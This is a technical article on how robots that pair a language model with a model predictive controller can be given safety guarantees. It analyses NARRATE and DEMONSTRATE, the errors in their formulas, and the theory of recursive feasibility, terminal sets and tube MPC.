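# Safety guarantees for robots that combine a language model with an optimal controller

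## How a language model and an optimal controller share the work

A large language model is a program, trained on large amounts of text, that answers a written prompt with more text. An optimal controller is a program that chooses a machine's movements by looking for those that minimise a cost function while satisfying certain conditions. Some robots combine the two. A person types an instruction such as "stack all cubes on top of the blue one", the language model translates it into a cost function and a set of conditions, and the controller works out how the arm should move.

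A language model and an optimal controller each make up for a weakness in the other. Language models can handle vague everyday wording, but they are slow, and the same prompt can produce different answers. Optimal controllers are fast and rest on decades of theory, but an engineer ordinarily has to write the problem in mathematical form. Under suitable assumptions, a controller can be guaranteed to satisfy the conditions in its problem. In the combined system, however, whether those conditions are the right ones depends on the language model, and no comparable theory guarantees that they are.

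In *NARRATE*, Ismail, Arbues and colleagues (2024) at ETH Zürich connected OpenAI's GPT-4 to the controller of a robot arm and let the model freely write the cost and constraints as mathematical expressions. In an earlier Google Research paper, *Language to rewards for robotic skill synthesis*, a language model wrote the reward (a cost with the sign reversed) and a controller found the motion. But as Ismail and colleagues point out, that model had to choose from a predefined library of functions and could not add constraints. They knew of no earlier work in which a language model supplied hard constraints for a robot.

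### The problem the controller solves

NARRATE's controller uses model predictive control (MPC), a method long used in chemical plants and refineries. The *state* is the list of numbers that describes the robot at one moment. In NARRATE's single-arm tasks, these four numbers are the gripper's three coordinates and its rotation about the vertical axis. The *input* is what the controller chooses, which here is the rate at which each of those numbers changes. A *model* predicts the next state from the current state and the input. The *cost* is a number that is lower when the movement serves the task better. A *constraint* is a condition that every planned state and input must meet, even if this raises the cost. The *horizon* is the number of steps the controller plans ahead.

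Suppose the gripper is 30 cm from its target, each step lasts 0.1 seconds and the speed limit is 0.5 metres per second, so the gripper can move at most 5 cm per step. With a horizon of four steps and the squared distance to the target as the cost, the best plan takes the gripper to 25, 20, 15 and then 10 cm from the target. The controller carries out only the first step. If a stiff joint leaves the gripper at 26 cm instead of 25, the controller computes a new plan from 26 cm. This constant replanning is much of the reason a crude model can be good enough for a real machine.

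The difference between a cost and a constraint is important for safety. If the target lies 2 cm inside a zone that the gripper must not enter, an engineer might express the ban as a cost by adding a penalty of nine times the squared depth of entry to the squared distance from the target. The total is then lowest 0.2 cm inside the zone, because a small violation reduces the distance term by more than it adds in penalty. A heavier penalty shrinks the violation but never quite removes it. If the engineer writes the ban as a constraint instead, the gripper stops at the edge.

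The full problem in NARRATE has the following parts, where x(k) is the planned state at step k, u(k) is the planned input, N is the horizon and Δt is the length of a step.

| Part | Formula | Who supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| Cost to minimise | c(x(k), u(k)), summed over k = 0, …, N−1 | Language model |
| Equality constraints | h(x(k), u(k)) = 0 | Language model |
| Inequality constraints | g(x(k), u(k)) ≤ 0 | Language model |
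| Motion model | x(k+1) = x(k) + Δt · u(k) | Engineers |
| Table-height limit | −z(k) ≤ 0, where z is the gripper's height above the table | Engineers |
| Speed limit | gripper speed within a set bound | Engineers |
| Starting point | x(0) = the state measured now | Sensors |

The first three rows change with every instruction. The constraints among them are *generated constraints*, which the language model writes for each task. Engineers add the table-height and speed limits to the model's output as *fixed constraints*, which the model cannot remove.

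If the solver finds a solution, every state in the plan satisfies both the generated and the fixed constraints. This is the controller's guarantee in its simplest form, and it also assumes that the measurements are right and that the gripper moves roughly as the model predicts. The model treats the gripper as a point that moves exactly as commanded, and it leaves out the elbow, the forearm and whatever the gripper is holding. If a 10 cm tool hangs from the gripper, a planned gripper height of 8 cm satisfies the table-height limit but drives the tool into the table.

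Textbook versions of MPC, such as the one in *ToMPC* (2026), add a separate cost and constraint for the last step of the horizon. NARRATE's optimization problem has neither. This matters for recursive feasibility, the property that if the problem has a solution now, it will have one at every later step.

### From "cook the steak" to motor torques

The software that builds and solves this problem has four blocks. The task planner and the optimisation designer form the language module, and the trajectory generator and the trajectory tracker form the control module. One test instruction was "cook the steak", given to two robot arms at a table with a steak, a stove and a two-handled frying pan.

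The *task planner* is GPT-4 with a prompt that describes the robots and objects and gives worked examples. It breaks the instruction into subtasks, still in ordinary English. One subtask is to bring both of the arms' grippers above the stove and keep the distance between them constant so that the pan does not fall.

The *optimisation designer* is also GPT-4, with a different prompt. It takes one subtask at a time and writes the cost function and constraints as expressions for CasADi, a software library for optimisation. For the pan, the cost function was the squared distance of the left gripper from a point 10 cm above the stove, plus the same for the right gripper. The only equality constraint required the distance between the grippers to equal their distance at the start, and there were no inequality constraints.

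The formula gives both grippers the same target point, but the constraint keeps them apart, so they can't both reach it. If the grippers are a distance D apart, the cost equals twice the squared distance of their midpoint from the target, plus D²/2. The cost is therefore lowest when the midpoint is on the target, which is sensible, but it doesn't depend on the direction from one gripper to the other. With the grippers 40 cm apart (a figure chosen for illustration), a pan tilted by 30 degrees, with one gripper 10 cm above the midpoint and the other 10 cm below it, has the same cost as a level pan. The constraints also allow the tilt. A person who asks for a steak assumes the pan will be level, but the formula doesn't include that requirement.

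The *trajectory generator* is the MPC controller. It replaces names such as "stove" with measured coordinates, adds the fixed constraints, and solves the problem again at every time step. The *trajectory tracker* then turns the planned path into motor commands. In the basic version, the desired acceleration is one constant times the position error plus another constant times the velocity error, so the tracker acts like a spring and damper between the gripper and the plan. A dynamic model of the arm converts that acceleration into joint torques. The guarantee on the plan applies to the arm only to the extent that the tracker keeps the arm close to the plan.

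NARRATE moves on to the next subtask when the cost falls below a threshold, the cost stops changing, or time runs out. Only the first is evidence that the arm has finished the job. In the pan example, the cost at each step can never fall below D²/2, which is 0.08 square metres for grippers 40 cm apart. Unless engineers set the threshold above that minimum, the subtask ends only when the cost stops changing or time runs out, and the same would happen if the pan had jammed on the way.

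Information flows mostly from the language module to the control module. The language module receives the instruction and a list of the objects in the scene, but no camera images or reports on how the movement is going. The control module uses feedback, and Ismail and colleagues assume that it knows the positions of the robot and all objects at all times.

Other robots use a vision-language-action model instead of solving an explicit optimisation problem. This is a single neural network that takes in camera images and an instruction and outputs motor commands. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) describes Google's RT-2 as a turning point for this approach because it treated robot actions as tokens, the units in which a language model produces text. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2* is a current example. Engineers don't have to specify a motion model for these networks, but the networks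 also contain no written constraints that anyone could inspect before the robot moves. *Intervention-Robust VLA* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) notes that training by imitation reproduces the demonstrated behaviour without enforcing safety, so even a well-trained network "cannot guarantee safe execution".

In *Large Language Models in the Loop*, a survey of language models in control systems, Du and Chan (2026) put networks that output actions directly among the designs with the weakest guarantees. They see the best balance in designs where the language model only adjusts the parameters of a controller that engineers have already certified. NARRATE falls between these two. Its controller is conventional, but the language model writes whole constraints, so any guarantee the controller offers applies to the constraints as the language model wrote them.

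### What generated constraints did in the experiments

Ismail and colleagues tested NARRATE in simulation on six tasks, with 50 runs of each. In three tasks, the robot arranged cubes into a tower, a pyramid or a flat letter L. In the fourth, it cleaned a pan with a sponge. The last two tasks, carrying a wet sponge to the sink without dripping and cooking a steak, needed two arms. They then repeated all six tasks with a version in which the language model wrote the cost function but no constraints.

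| Task | Success, with generated constraints | Success, without | Failure by collision, with | Failure by collision, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack | 92% | 50% | 2% | 48% |
| L-shape | 58% | 24% | 12% | 66% |
| Pyramid | 76% | 32% | 2% | 58% |
| Clean plate | 62% | 64% | 4% | 10% |
| Move wet sponge | 68% | 64% | 16% | 18% |
| Cook steak | 30% | 0% | 30% | 50% |

The constraints had a large effect on the cube task that is hard to dismiss. An arm placing a fourth cube on a tower has to go around the other three, and the constraints make it do so. Successful runs were also faster with constraints, averaging 23 seconds across the single-arm tasks compared with 38 without them, and the gripper took a shorter path. Without constraints, the prompt had to send the gripper above an object before lowering it, which made the path longer.

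The constraints made hardly any difference to success in the two sponge tasks. In Cook Steak, however, the arms never completed the task without the constraint that kept the grippers a constant distance apart, so that constraint was needed for the task itself and was only incidentally a safety measure.

The collision columns count only runs that failed because of a collision, such as a gripper knocking over the tower, so they omit harmless bumps in successful runs. The 2% figure represents one run out of 50, and its exact 95% confidence interval reaches almost 11%. That upper limit is far below 48% but well above the rates one would want near people.

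Fewer collisions did not always mean more successes, because other failures replaced some of the collisions. In L-shape, the share of runs that failed through bad planning rose from 10% to 30% when the constraints were added. This is probably because a run that no longer ends in a collision can go on long enough for a bad plan to show, not because the constraints made the planning worse. Ismail and colleagues trace most failures to incoherent plans from the language module, which acts as the task planner. Success was highest when a human expert replaced it and supplied the subtasks one at a time.

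NARRATE had a higher success rate than two other systems, Code as Policies and VoxPoser, in five of the six tasks. The exception was Stack, where Code as Policies reached 98%. In Code as Policies a language model writes robot programs in Python, and in VoxPoser it writes code that builds three-dimensional cost maps.

Ismail and colleagues ran each of the four single-arm tasks ten times on a real arm, a Franka Emika Panda with two depth cameras. The success rate was 70% in Stack and L-shape and 90% in Pyramid and Clean Plate. Three of the ten Stack runs failed because of collisions, compared with one in fifty in simulation. Ismail and colleagues describe many of the collisions as mild and attribute them to errors from the cameras, whose position estimates could be off by about 1 cm. A constraint that keeps the gripper 1 cm clear of a cube gives no protection if the cube is 1 cm nearer than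 estimated. The explanation is plausible, since the collision rate for Code as Policies in stacking also rose, from zero in simulation to 30% on the real arm. The evidence is thin, though, because the other three tasks had no collision failures on the real arm, so the whole increase comes from three Stack runs.

These results are from 2024, and newer models have long surpassed the one used, so a current model would very likely plan better. Ismail and colleagues acknowledge a more lasting limitation: safe execution is not guaranteed, because "there is no verification for the constraints predicted by the LLM". The language model's output may also not be a usable mathematical function, in which case the task fails. They name safety guarantees for both the language module and the control module as future work.

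### DEMONSTRATE: taking the formulas away from the language model

*DEMONSTRATE* (Rickenbach, Lee and colleagues, 2025) is a successor to *NARRATE* that appeared a year later and shares two of its authors. It criticizes three features of the earlier design: *NARRATE* needs worked examples that only a control engineer can write, small changes in the prompt can change its success rate a great deal, and it doesn't test for hallucination (confident output without a basis) before the arm moves.

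In the system built by Rickenbach and colleagues, the language model still splits the instruction into subtasks but no longer writes formulas. Each subtask becomes an embedding, a list of several hundred numbers that represents its meaning, and a small neural network maps the embedding to a set of weights. The controller minimizes a cost, which is the weighted sum of features that engineers chose in advance. Rickenbach and colleagues trained the network on 20 demonstrations of each of 90 subtasks, all produced in simulation by an existing controller.

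The constraints also come from demonstrations. The method takes a demonstration in which the arm made a detour and generates random lower-cost alternatives. If the demonstrator was close to optimal, it must have avoided these alternatives because they broke some rule, so the method looks for a constraint that allows the demonstrated path and excludes them. This inference fails if the demonstrator was merely clumsy. All tasks in the family share the resulting constraint, so the language model can no longer omit it or get it wrong, but it also can't add a constraint for a hazard that was missing from the demonstrations.

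DEMONSTRATE also checks each subtask before execution. It expresses the new embedding as a combination of the example embeddings and measures how large the coefficients must be. If they exceed a threshold set by the user (3.0 in the paper's examples), the task planner must try again, and after five failed attempts the robot refuses the task. In one test, the demonstrations covered drawer movements of 4 to 12 cm. The robot opened the drawer by 5.8 cm when commanded to open it by 5 cm, and by 8.9 cm when commanded to open it by 10 cm. It refused to open it by 15 cm.

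The score is a useful warning, but no theorem links a low score to a correct cost or a safe movement, and a familiar subtask can still be the wrong one for the instruction. The formula also ignores any part of the new embedding that no combination of the examples can reproduce, and 90 examples can span at most 90 of the 300 or more dimensions. An embedding at right angles to every example would score zero and pass. Real sentences are unlikely to produce such an embedding, but the case shows that the score does not measure distance from the training data.

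In 50 simulated runs per task, DEMONSTRATE succeeded in 88% of runs in Stack, 60% in L-shape, 80% in Pyramid and 94% in wiping the pan. The wiping result is a large gain on the 62% achieved by NARRATE, the older system, and the other results are close to NARRATE's. Collisions still caused 8% of runs to fail in L-shape, 10% in Pyramid and 4% in wiping, but none in Stack. Rickenbach and colleagues mistakenly give NARRATE's collision rate in Pyramid as 22%. In the original table, 22% is the rate of planning failures and the collision rate is 2%, so by the original figures DEMONSTRATE collided more often than NARRATE in that task.

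DEMONSTRATE narrowed the range of errors the language module can make, but it did not provide the guarantees that NARRATE had set as a goal. It ensures only that every cost it produces is a combination of known features. *CoRAL* (2026) still uses the older division of labour, in which a language model writes the cost function for an MPC controller that samples many candidate movements. The model is prompted to write contact constraints as weighted terms of the cost, which makes them penalties that the controller can trade against progress. Du and Chan, in a 2026 survey, still call the widespread lack of formal stability proofs the field's central open problem. They explain that nobody can yet put a reliable bound on the language model's error, and that the available theory requires such a bound to guarantee anything about the robot.

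## What has to be true for the robot to be safe

A claim that a robot is safe, or a bound on its language model's error, means little without a definition of "safe" or "error". A guarantee has four parts. The *property* is what should hold, for example that the gripper never goes below the tabletop. The *assumptions* are the facts that the claim relies on. The *strength* is whether the claim is that the property holds in every case that meets the assumptions, that it holds with a stated probability, or only that it held in the tests. The *evidence* is the reason to believe the claim, such as a proof or a record of test runs. NARRATE supports claims of all three strengths.

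| Property | Assumptions | Strength | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The planned gripper height is never below the tabletop | The solver finds a solution, and the measured starting point is right | Every case | Proof: the height limit is a constraint of the problem |
| Fewer than 11% of Stack runs fail through a collision | New runs resemble the simulated ones, with the same language model and prompt | 95% confidence | Statistics on 50 runs |
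| A Stack run does not fail through a collision | None, since the claim covers only the runs already made | Observed in 49 of 50 runs | The test record |

The claim about planned height is the strongest but covers the least, since it leaves out the real arm's tracking errors and anything hanging from the gripper. If an assumption is false, the proof is still valid but guarantees nothing about the robot. *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs, 2026) points out that many assumptions behind formal methods, such as perfect models of the robot and its surroundings, do not hold in practice.

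If a robot hits no one in a thousand trials, its manufacturer has evidence that collisions are improbable, but would overstate that evidence by saying that the robot cannot hit anyone. In *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots*, Sinha, Dixit and colleagues (2026) expect the safety case for a general-purpose robot (the documented argument that it is safe enough to use) to rely heavily on testing. Because testing for danger in the real world is itself dangerous, they expect most tests to use simulations or written questions. Evidence from simulation also depends on the assumption that the simulation resembles the real world. They also ask for measures that grade failures by severity, which NARRATE's collision rates do not do.

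### Safety and task success

Temporal logic, a formal language for rules about order and time, makes it easy to state the difference between safety and success. In Tumova and colleagues' notation, G φ means that φ holds at every moment and F φ means that φ holds at some moment. For stacking cubes, safety is G(no collision) and success is F(all cubes stacked). A robot that never moves satisfies the safety rule but doesn't complete the task, while a robot that bumps into someone's hand and still stacks all the cubes completes the task but breaks the safety rule.

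A success rate is poor evidence of safety. *Subtle Risks, Critical Failures* (2025) cites studies in which language models did well on standard benchmarks but failed to ensure physical safety when they controlled a robot.

Some safety rules, however, require the robot to act. For example, a robot that lights the stove should turn it off within ten minutes. *Signal temporal logic* adds time limits to the operators, so the rule becomes G(stove on ⇒ F[0, 10 min] stove off). Without the deadline, nobody could ever establish that the robot had broken the rule, because it might still turn the stove off later. A robot that freezes with the stove on breaks this rule once the ten minutes pass, so stopping is not a safe fallback for every task.

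### Physical safety and safety that depends on meaning

For most of its history, robot safety has meant physical safety, with no collisions, falls or excessive force. Sinha and colleagues define it as keeping the robot and its environment out of an unsafe set of physical states. This definition suits optimal control because a constraint specifies which states to avoid.

A robot can respect every such limit and still hand a hot pan to a child. Avoiding this kind of harm depends on knowing what objects are and what people do with them. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) calls this *semantic safety* and provides the ASIMOV Benchmark, a collection of datasets for testing it. Sinha and colleagues give examples of unsafe actions, such as serving peanuts to someone with an allergy, handing an uncut blueberry to a one-year-old and leaving a blanket on a space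 heater.

Suppose a robot arm passes a cold pan across a table to an adult, then passes the same pan, heated to 200 °C, to a child, along the same path and at the same speed. NARRATE's state records only the gripper's position and rotation, so both movements have the same states and inputs. Any constraint that forbids the dangerous handover therefore also forbids the harmless one.

Engineers can solve this problem by adding the pan's temperature and the recipient's age to the quantities in the formula. The controller can then avoid "above 50 °C and the recipient is a child" like any other unsafe set. But it is hard to know in advance which quantities will matter. Sinha and colleagues consider it extremely challenging to define a state space that captures both the physics and the meaning of a scene, and infeasible to list all the rules. This difficulty is also the best argument for having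 a language model identify what matters, since its training text contains a great deal about children and hot pans.

A robot can know what a pan is and still move it dangerously. *What Breaks Embodied AI Security* (2026) describes decisions that are semantically correct but dangerous because of geometry or dynamics. Passing a cold pan to an adult is a sensible plan, but the arm may swing the pan into the adult's head. *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (2025) finds that research is divided in the same way, with traditional robot safety overlooking context and language-model safety overlooking physical risk.

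There is no sharp line between physical and semantic safety. Sinha and colleagues place hazards on a spectrum according to how much the judgement depends on context and how long the harm takes to arrive. Delayed harm is a particular problem for model predictive control (MPC). A controller that plans four steps of 0.1 seconds ahead can predict a collision 0.3 seconds away, but a blanket on a heater may take twenty minutes to catch fire. The plan is too short to include the fire, so someone has to write a rule against putting the blanket on the heater.

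### Six conditions for a safe movement

Every movement the robot makes must be one the person would accept as safe, including under safety requirements they took for granted. A robot with a language module and a control module meets this standard if six conditions hold throughout the task.

| Condition | What has to hold | Responsible module |
|---|---|---|
| Well formed | The output consists of functions that the solver can evaluate at every state the robot may reach | Language |
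| Faithful | The person would accept as safe every movement that satisfies the constraints | Language |
| Grounded | Every symbol refers to the right object or quantity, with a value correct to within a stated error | Language for the choice of symbol, control for its value |
| Feasible | At every step, at least one plan satisfies all the constraints | Both |
| Enforced | The real machine satisfies the constraints, both at the time steps and between them | Control |
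| On time | Every constraint and every command takes effect before a stated deadline | Both |

A well-formed output gives the controller a problem to solve. If the problem is feasible and the controller solves it in time, the robot has a plan. Enforcement ensures that the robot's actual movement satisfies the formulas, grounding ensures that the formulas refer to the right things, and faithfulness ensures that any movement satisfying them is acceptable. Each of these six conditions can fail even when the other five hold.

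The formulas that the language model writes must be **well formed**, so that the solver can evaluate them. For example, to keep the gripper exactly one metre from the origin, the model has to write an expression that the solver can compare with zero, such as 1 − ‖x‖. If it writes the equation ‖x‖ = 1 instead, the program reports an error and the arm does not start. NARRATE's prompt warns against this mistake. A formula can also fail after the arm has started. One that divides by the distance to the target fails when the gripper reaches the target, because the distance is then zero.

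The constraints must be **faithful**. If A is the set of movements that satisfy the generated and fixed constraints, and S is the set that the person would accept as safe, then all of A must lie within S. This includes movements other than the optimal one, because a disturbance can push the robot onto one of them. The robot may do harm if A is too large, as with the pan that can tilt by 30 degrees without penalty. If A is too small, the robot may fail at its task without hurting anyone.

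People who write formulas by hand also make such mistakes. Tumova and colleagues describe a mobile robot that has to avoid an epoxy floor, but they print the rule as ¬G epoxy, "not always on the epoxy". A robot that starts anywhere else satisfies that formula immediately and may then cross the epoxy. The rule they describe in words is G ¬epoxy, "always off the epoxy".

The two-arm prompt that Ismail and colleagues published contains a similar mistake in a worked example meant to show the language model how to write a cost. The query is to move the left gripper to the point (20, 5, 20) cm, but a misplaced bracket makes the cost square the target's coordinates instead of the distance to it. In metres, 0.2, 0.05 and 0.2 become 0.04, 0.0025 and 0.04. With the right gripper at rest, the cost is therefore lowest when the left one is at (4, 0.25, 4) cm, about 23 cm from the requested point.

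An omission can be just as serious. NARRATE prompts its task planner to name every object the gripper must avoid, and its optimisation designer to add avoidance constraints for other objects only if the gripper is moving to or near them. If the planner omits a mug halfway along the path, the designer will, as instructed, omit it too. Faithfulness also has to cover the whole sequence of subtasks. In an example from Sinha and colleagues, loosening a container's lid early in the task makes some ways of gripping it unsafe later.

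The symbols in the formula must be **grounded**, meaning that each is linked to the right thing in the world. Suppose the formula correctly requires the gripper to stay 10 cm from a mug of hot tea, and there are two mugs on the table. If the vision system swaps their labels, the controller keeps the gripper away from the cold mug and knocks over the hot one. In temporal logic, a *labelling function* provides the link by assigning to each state the set of basic statements that are true in it. As Tumova and colleagues note, a statement such as "the robot is at a safe distance from a human" depends on the person's position as well as the robot's, so its truth can change while the robot stands still. Their formula for the mobile robot also uses the symbol "recharge", but their list of symbols has "charger" instead, so a program would have to either treat the two as the same without confirmation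 or stop.

**The constraints must be feasible.** A person might reasonably ask for the two grippers to stay 40 cm apart, and also for both to stay within 15 cm of the centre of the stove. Two points within 15 cm of the same centre are at most 30 cm apart, so no plan meets both requests. With hard constraints, the solver reports that there is no solution. NARRATE states the problem with hard constraints, but its software treats the generated constraints as soft, which means it penalises violations very heavily instead of forbidding them. The solver can then return a plan even when every plan breaks a rule, and the robot carries it out unless another part of the program checks the size of the violation.

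The control module must enforce each constraint between planned steps as well as at them. Suppose a gripper moves 5 cm per step and must stay at least 2 cm from the centre of a thin glass. If it is 2.5 cm to the left of the centre at one step and 2.5 cm to the right at the next, both planned states satisfy the constraint, but the straight path between them goes through the glass. A larger margin or a check of the path between steps would prevent this.

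**The constraint has to arrive on time.** Suppose a child reaches across the table, and the language model takes three seconds to write a correct constraint that keeps the arm away from the child. A gripper moving at 0.5 metres per second travels 1.5 metres before the constraint arrives. Sinha and colleagues warn that mismatches in timing or representation between a planner and a controller can produce unsafe behaviour that neither would produce alone, and such faults are hard to find by testing the modules one at a time.

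A program can detect some of these failures, namely a formula that doesn't run, a problem without a solution or a missed deadline, and then switch to a fallback. An unfaithful or badly grounded formula produces no error, because the solver processes it like any other problem. Detecting it requires an independent statement of what the person wanted.

### One cube on top of another

The NARRATE preprint gives an objective function and an avoidance constraint for placing a cube on a blue one. Taken literally, neither would keep the cubes safe. The calculation below is not from the paper and applies only to the preprint's formulas. Ismail and colleagues presented the work at IROS 2024, a robotics conference, and the proceedings version may differ.

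Suppose a cube's edge length d is 4 cm. The blue cube stands on the table, so its centre is at a height of 2 cm. A second cube stacked on top of it should have its centre at 6 cm. But the printed cost is lowest at a height of −2 cm, which is d below the blue cube's centre and inside the table.

With the fixed table-height limit, the best permitted point is at height zero, in the middle of the blue cube's bottom face. The limit stops the gripper from entering the table but doesn't protect the blue cube. The avoidance constraint doesn't either, even if it applies to that cube, because it requires a distance of at least d/2 from a cube's centre and this point is exactly d/2 away.

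The minus sign is probably a misprint. The formula for the pan adds 10 cm to the height of the stove, and the worked examples in NARRATE's prompt also add an object's height when the gripper has to go above it. But the formula with the minus sign runs without error, and the task might even succeed. If the carried cube comes down squarely on the blue one and jams there, the cost stops changing, NARRATE moves on to the next subtask and the gripper opens. The cube is then where the person wanted it, so an engineer who counted only successes would not notice the mistake.

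The avoidance distance is a separate problem. The formula for it also runs without error, but two cubes side by side touch when their centres are d apart, so a limit of d/2 lets a carried cube overlap another one by as much as 2 cm. NARRATE's software enforces a larger distance than the printed formula. It applies each generated inequality to seven small spheres around the gripper and, when the gripper is closed, to a sphere with a radius of 3 cm around whatever it holds. For a carried cube, the 3 cm sphere would raise the limit from 2 cm to 5 cm.

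No single minimum distance between the cubes' centres both allows stacking and rules out every collision. Even a 5 cm limit allows some overlaps. If the carried cube is offset from the other by 3.6 cm both forwards and sideways, the centres are 5.1 cm apart and the cubes overlap by 4 mm each way. Ruling out every overlap would require a limit of √3 · d, or 6.9 cm, the distance between the centres when two cubes meet corner to corner. But in a finished stack the centres are only 4 cm apart, so a 6.9 cm limit would forbid the task. A 5 cm limit would too, unless the robot dropped the cube the last centimetre.

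A different constraint, max(|Δx|, |Δy|, |Δz|) ≥ d, permits the finished stack and forbids all overlap. Here Δx, Δy and Δz are the offsets between the cubes' centres along the three axes. This works only if the faces of the two cubes are parallel. If the gripper turns the carried cube by 45 degrees about the vertical axis, its edges reach 2.8 cm from its centre instead of 2 cm, and the two cubes can collide when their centres are 4.5 cm apart.

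## What the controller can guarantee when its problem is fixed

Control theorists have proved a good deal about the case where the language model has written faithful constraints, every symbol refers to the right object, and nobody changes the problem while the robot moves. Their proofs need more than a controller that respects its constraints over a short horizon, because the robot may already be heading for a crash.

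A cart that rolls towards a wall at 1 m/s and can brake at 2 m/s² needs 25 cm to stop. Its controller plans 0.3 seconds ahead in steps of 0.1 seconds, and the only constraint is that the cart must not reach the wall. If the wall is 22 cm away, the problem has a solution, since under full braking the cart travels only 21 cm in that time. But the plan ends with the cart 1 cm from the wall and still moving at 0.4 m/s, when it needs another 4 cm to stop. After one step of full braking, the cart is 13 cm from the wall and moving at 0.8 m/s. Even with the brakes fully on, it would travel 15 cm in the next 0.3 seconds, so the solver finds no solution and the cart hits the wall at about 0.35 m/s.

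The online course page *Recursive feasibility* shows a simulated controller failing in this way, with "NaN" (not a number) in place of the next state. It also gives the hypothetical example of the same failure in a car's anti-lock brakes.

A horizon of 0.5 seconds would prevent the crash, because a cart at 1 m/s can stop within that time and the solver would detect the problem early enough to brake. At 2 m/s, the cart needs a full second to stop, so a 0.5-second horizon is too short. A more general remedy is to constrain where the plan may end.

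### Invariant sets and the shifted plan

The graduate textbook *Model Predictive Control* (Rawlings, Mayne and Diehl, 2017) calls a set of states *control invariant* if, from every state in it, some permitted input keeps the system in the set. For the cart, the states with d ≥ v²/4 form such a set, where d is the distance to the wall in metres and v is the speed in metres per second. Full braking reduces d and v²/4 by the same amount, so it keeps a cart that starts in the set inside it until the cart stops. At 0.22 m and 1 m/s, the cart is already outside the set.

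Every plan must end in a *terminal set*, a control invariant set that lies entirely within the constraints. This condition makes the problem recursively feasible, meaning that once it is solvable, it stays solvable. The proof, which follows, assumes an exact model and fixed constraints, as *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) points out.

1. The solver finds inputs u(0), …, u(N−1) that take the robot through the states x(1), …, x(N). All of them satisfy the constraints, and x(N) lies in the terminal set.
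2. The robot applies u(0). Because the model is exact, it arrives at x(1).
3. Shift the old plan forward by dropping u(0). The remaining inputs u(1), …, u(N−1) lead from x(1) to x(N), through states that satisfied the constraints before and still do.
4. Append one more input that keeps the robot in the terminal set. Invariance ensures that such an input exists.
5. The shifted plan has the right length, satisfies every constraint and ends in the terminal set. The new problem therefore has at least one solution, and the same argument applies at the next step.

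Suppose the cart is 40 cm from the wall. One valid plan coasts for one step and brakes for two, which leaves the cart 14 cm from the wall at 0.6 m/s. At that speed, it needs 9 cm to stop. The shifted plan brakes for all three steps and leaves the cart 9 cm from the wall at 0.4 m/s, when it needs 4 cm to stop.

The controller normally solves the problem again and finds a better plan than the shifted one. But the shifted plan needs no solver, so the controller can use it as a backup if the solver fails.

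The choice of terminal set affects which tasks the robot can start. If the plan must end the 0.3 seconds at a standstill, a cart at 1 m/s has no valid plan even with the wall 10 m away, because it can slow by only 0.6 m/s in that time. *Implementation of Linear Model Predictive Control* (2021) recommends a large terminal set for this reason. It also notes that if the terminal set is the largest invariant set, the problem has a solution from exactly the states in that set. With that set, the controller accepts a cart starting at 1 m/s if the wall is at least 25 cm away and rejects it if the wall is 22 cm away.

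Finding the set for a real robot takes work. In the textbook's method for nonlinear systems, engineers approximate the motion near the target with a linear model and choose a simple feedback rule that is stable for it. They then shrink an ellipsoid around the target until the rule respects all constraints inside it and the approximation error no longer matters. *SDC-Based Model Predictive Control* (2025) describes the same kind of calculation for quadrotor drones, which is done before the flight and is required for the proof. Benders, Ferranti and Köhler (2025) acknowledge in *A Step-by-step Guide on Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* that a suitable set does not always exist.

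### What stability asks of the cost

The proof above allows a cart to stay parked 2 m from its target forever. To show that the robot also reaches its target, theorists prove *stability*, which requires conditions on the cost function.

In the textbook's version, the cost of a single step, ℓ(x, u), is zero at the target and at least as large as some function that grows with the distance from it. The plan also pays a *terminal cost* V(x(N)) for its last state. From every state x in the terminal set, some permitted input u must lead to a next state x⁺ in the set with

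V(x⁺) ≤ V(x) − ℓ(x, u).

The appended step must lower the terminal cost by at least the cost of that step. The shifted plan's cost is then at most the old plan's cost minus the cost of the step the robot has just taken. The new optimal plan's cost is no higher than the shifted plan's, so the optimal cost keeps falling and the robot approaches the target. The full theorem also requires continuous functions and an upper bound on the optimal cost that shrinks to zero at the target.

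One of the textbook's examples has the motion model x⁺ = x + u, inputs between −1 and 1, a step cost of ½(x² + u²), and a terminal cost of ½x². This terminal cost fails the condition everywhere except at the target, because no input lowers ½x² by as much as the step cost. A short calculation shows that multiplying the terminal cost by 1.62 satisfies the condition for every x within 1.6 of the target. Rawlings and colleagues report that the original version is also stable. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a controller that fails it may still work, even if no one has proved that it will.

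Terminal constraints make the optimisation harder, so engineers often want to omit them. The textbook presents a 2006 result by Limon and colleagues showing that the optimal plan still ends in the terminal set without these constraints if the terminal cost has a large enough weight and the robot starts in a certain region. However, engineers still need the terminal set and the terminal cost to calculate that region, and NARRATE has neither.

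### Disturbances and tubes

Disturbances, model errors and errors in the measured state can all destroy recursive feasibility, because the robot no longer arrives exactly at x(1). The usual remedy is *tube MPC*, in which the controller plans with the ideal model but keeps the plan away from the limits by a margin that covers the largest possible deviation. The *tube* is the region around the plan that the real robot cannot leave.

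Suppose a gripper moves along a line, and an unknown disturbance pushes it by up to 0.5 cm at each step. Without correction, it could be 5 cm off its plan after ten steps. If the controller corrects half of the deviation at every step, the gripper stays within 1 cm of the plan, because a deviation of at most 1 cm shrinks to at most 0.5 cm before the next push adds at most 0.5 cm. To keep the gripper at least 5 cm from a glass, engineers *tighten* the constraint in the planning problem to 6 cm. The corrections also use up to 0.5 cm of movement per step, so if the gripper can move at most 5 cm per step, the plan may use only 4.5 cm.

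The shifted-plan argument still works if the next plan can start from the position that the old plan predicted, which is at most 1 cm from the measured one. If the next plan had to start from the measured position, the rest of the old plan could not be reused, because it starts from the predicted position.

Where the planner works with the real state instead, the terminal set has to withstand disturbances. *Data-driven distributionally robust MPC for constrained stochastic systems* (2021) requires a *robust positive invariant* set, in which a fixed rule for choosing inputs keeps the next state inside the set whatever the disturbance. If the cart's brakes can deliver anything between 1.8 and 2 m/s², the set has to be based on 1.8, and the distance needed to stop from 1 m/s grows from 25 to 28 cm. Designing for the worst case makes terminal sets smaller. *Adaptive Model Predictive Safety Certification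 for Learning-based Control* (2021) recovers some of the loss with a tube whose size can vary along the plan, and enlarges the terminal set using the controller's earlier solutions.

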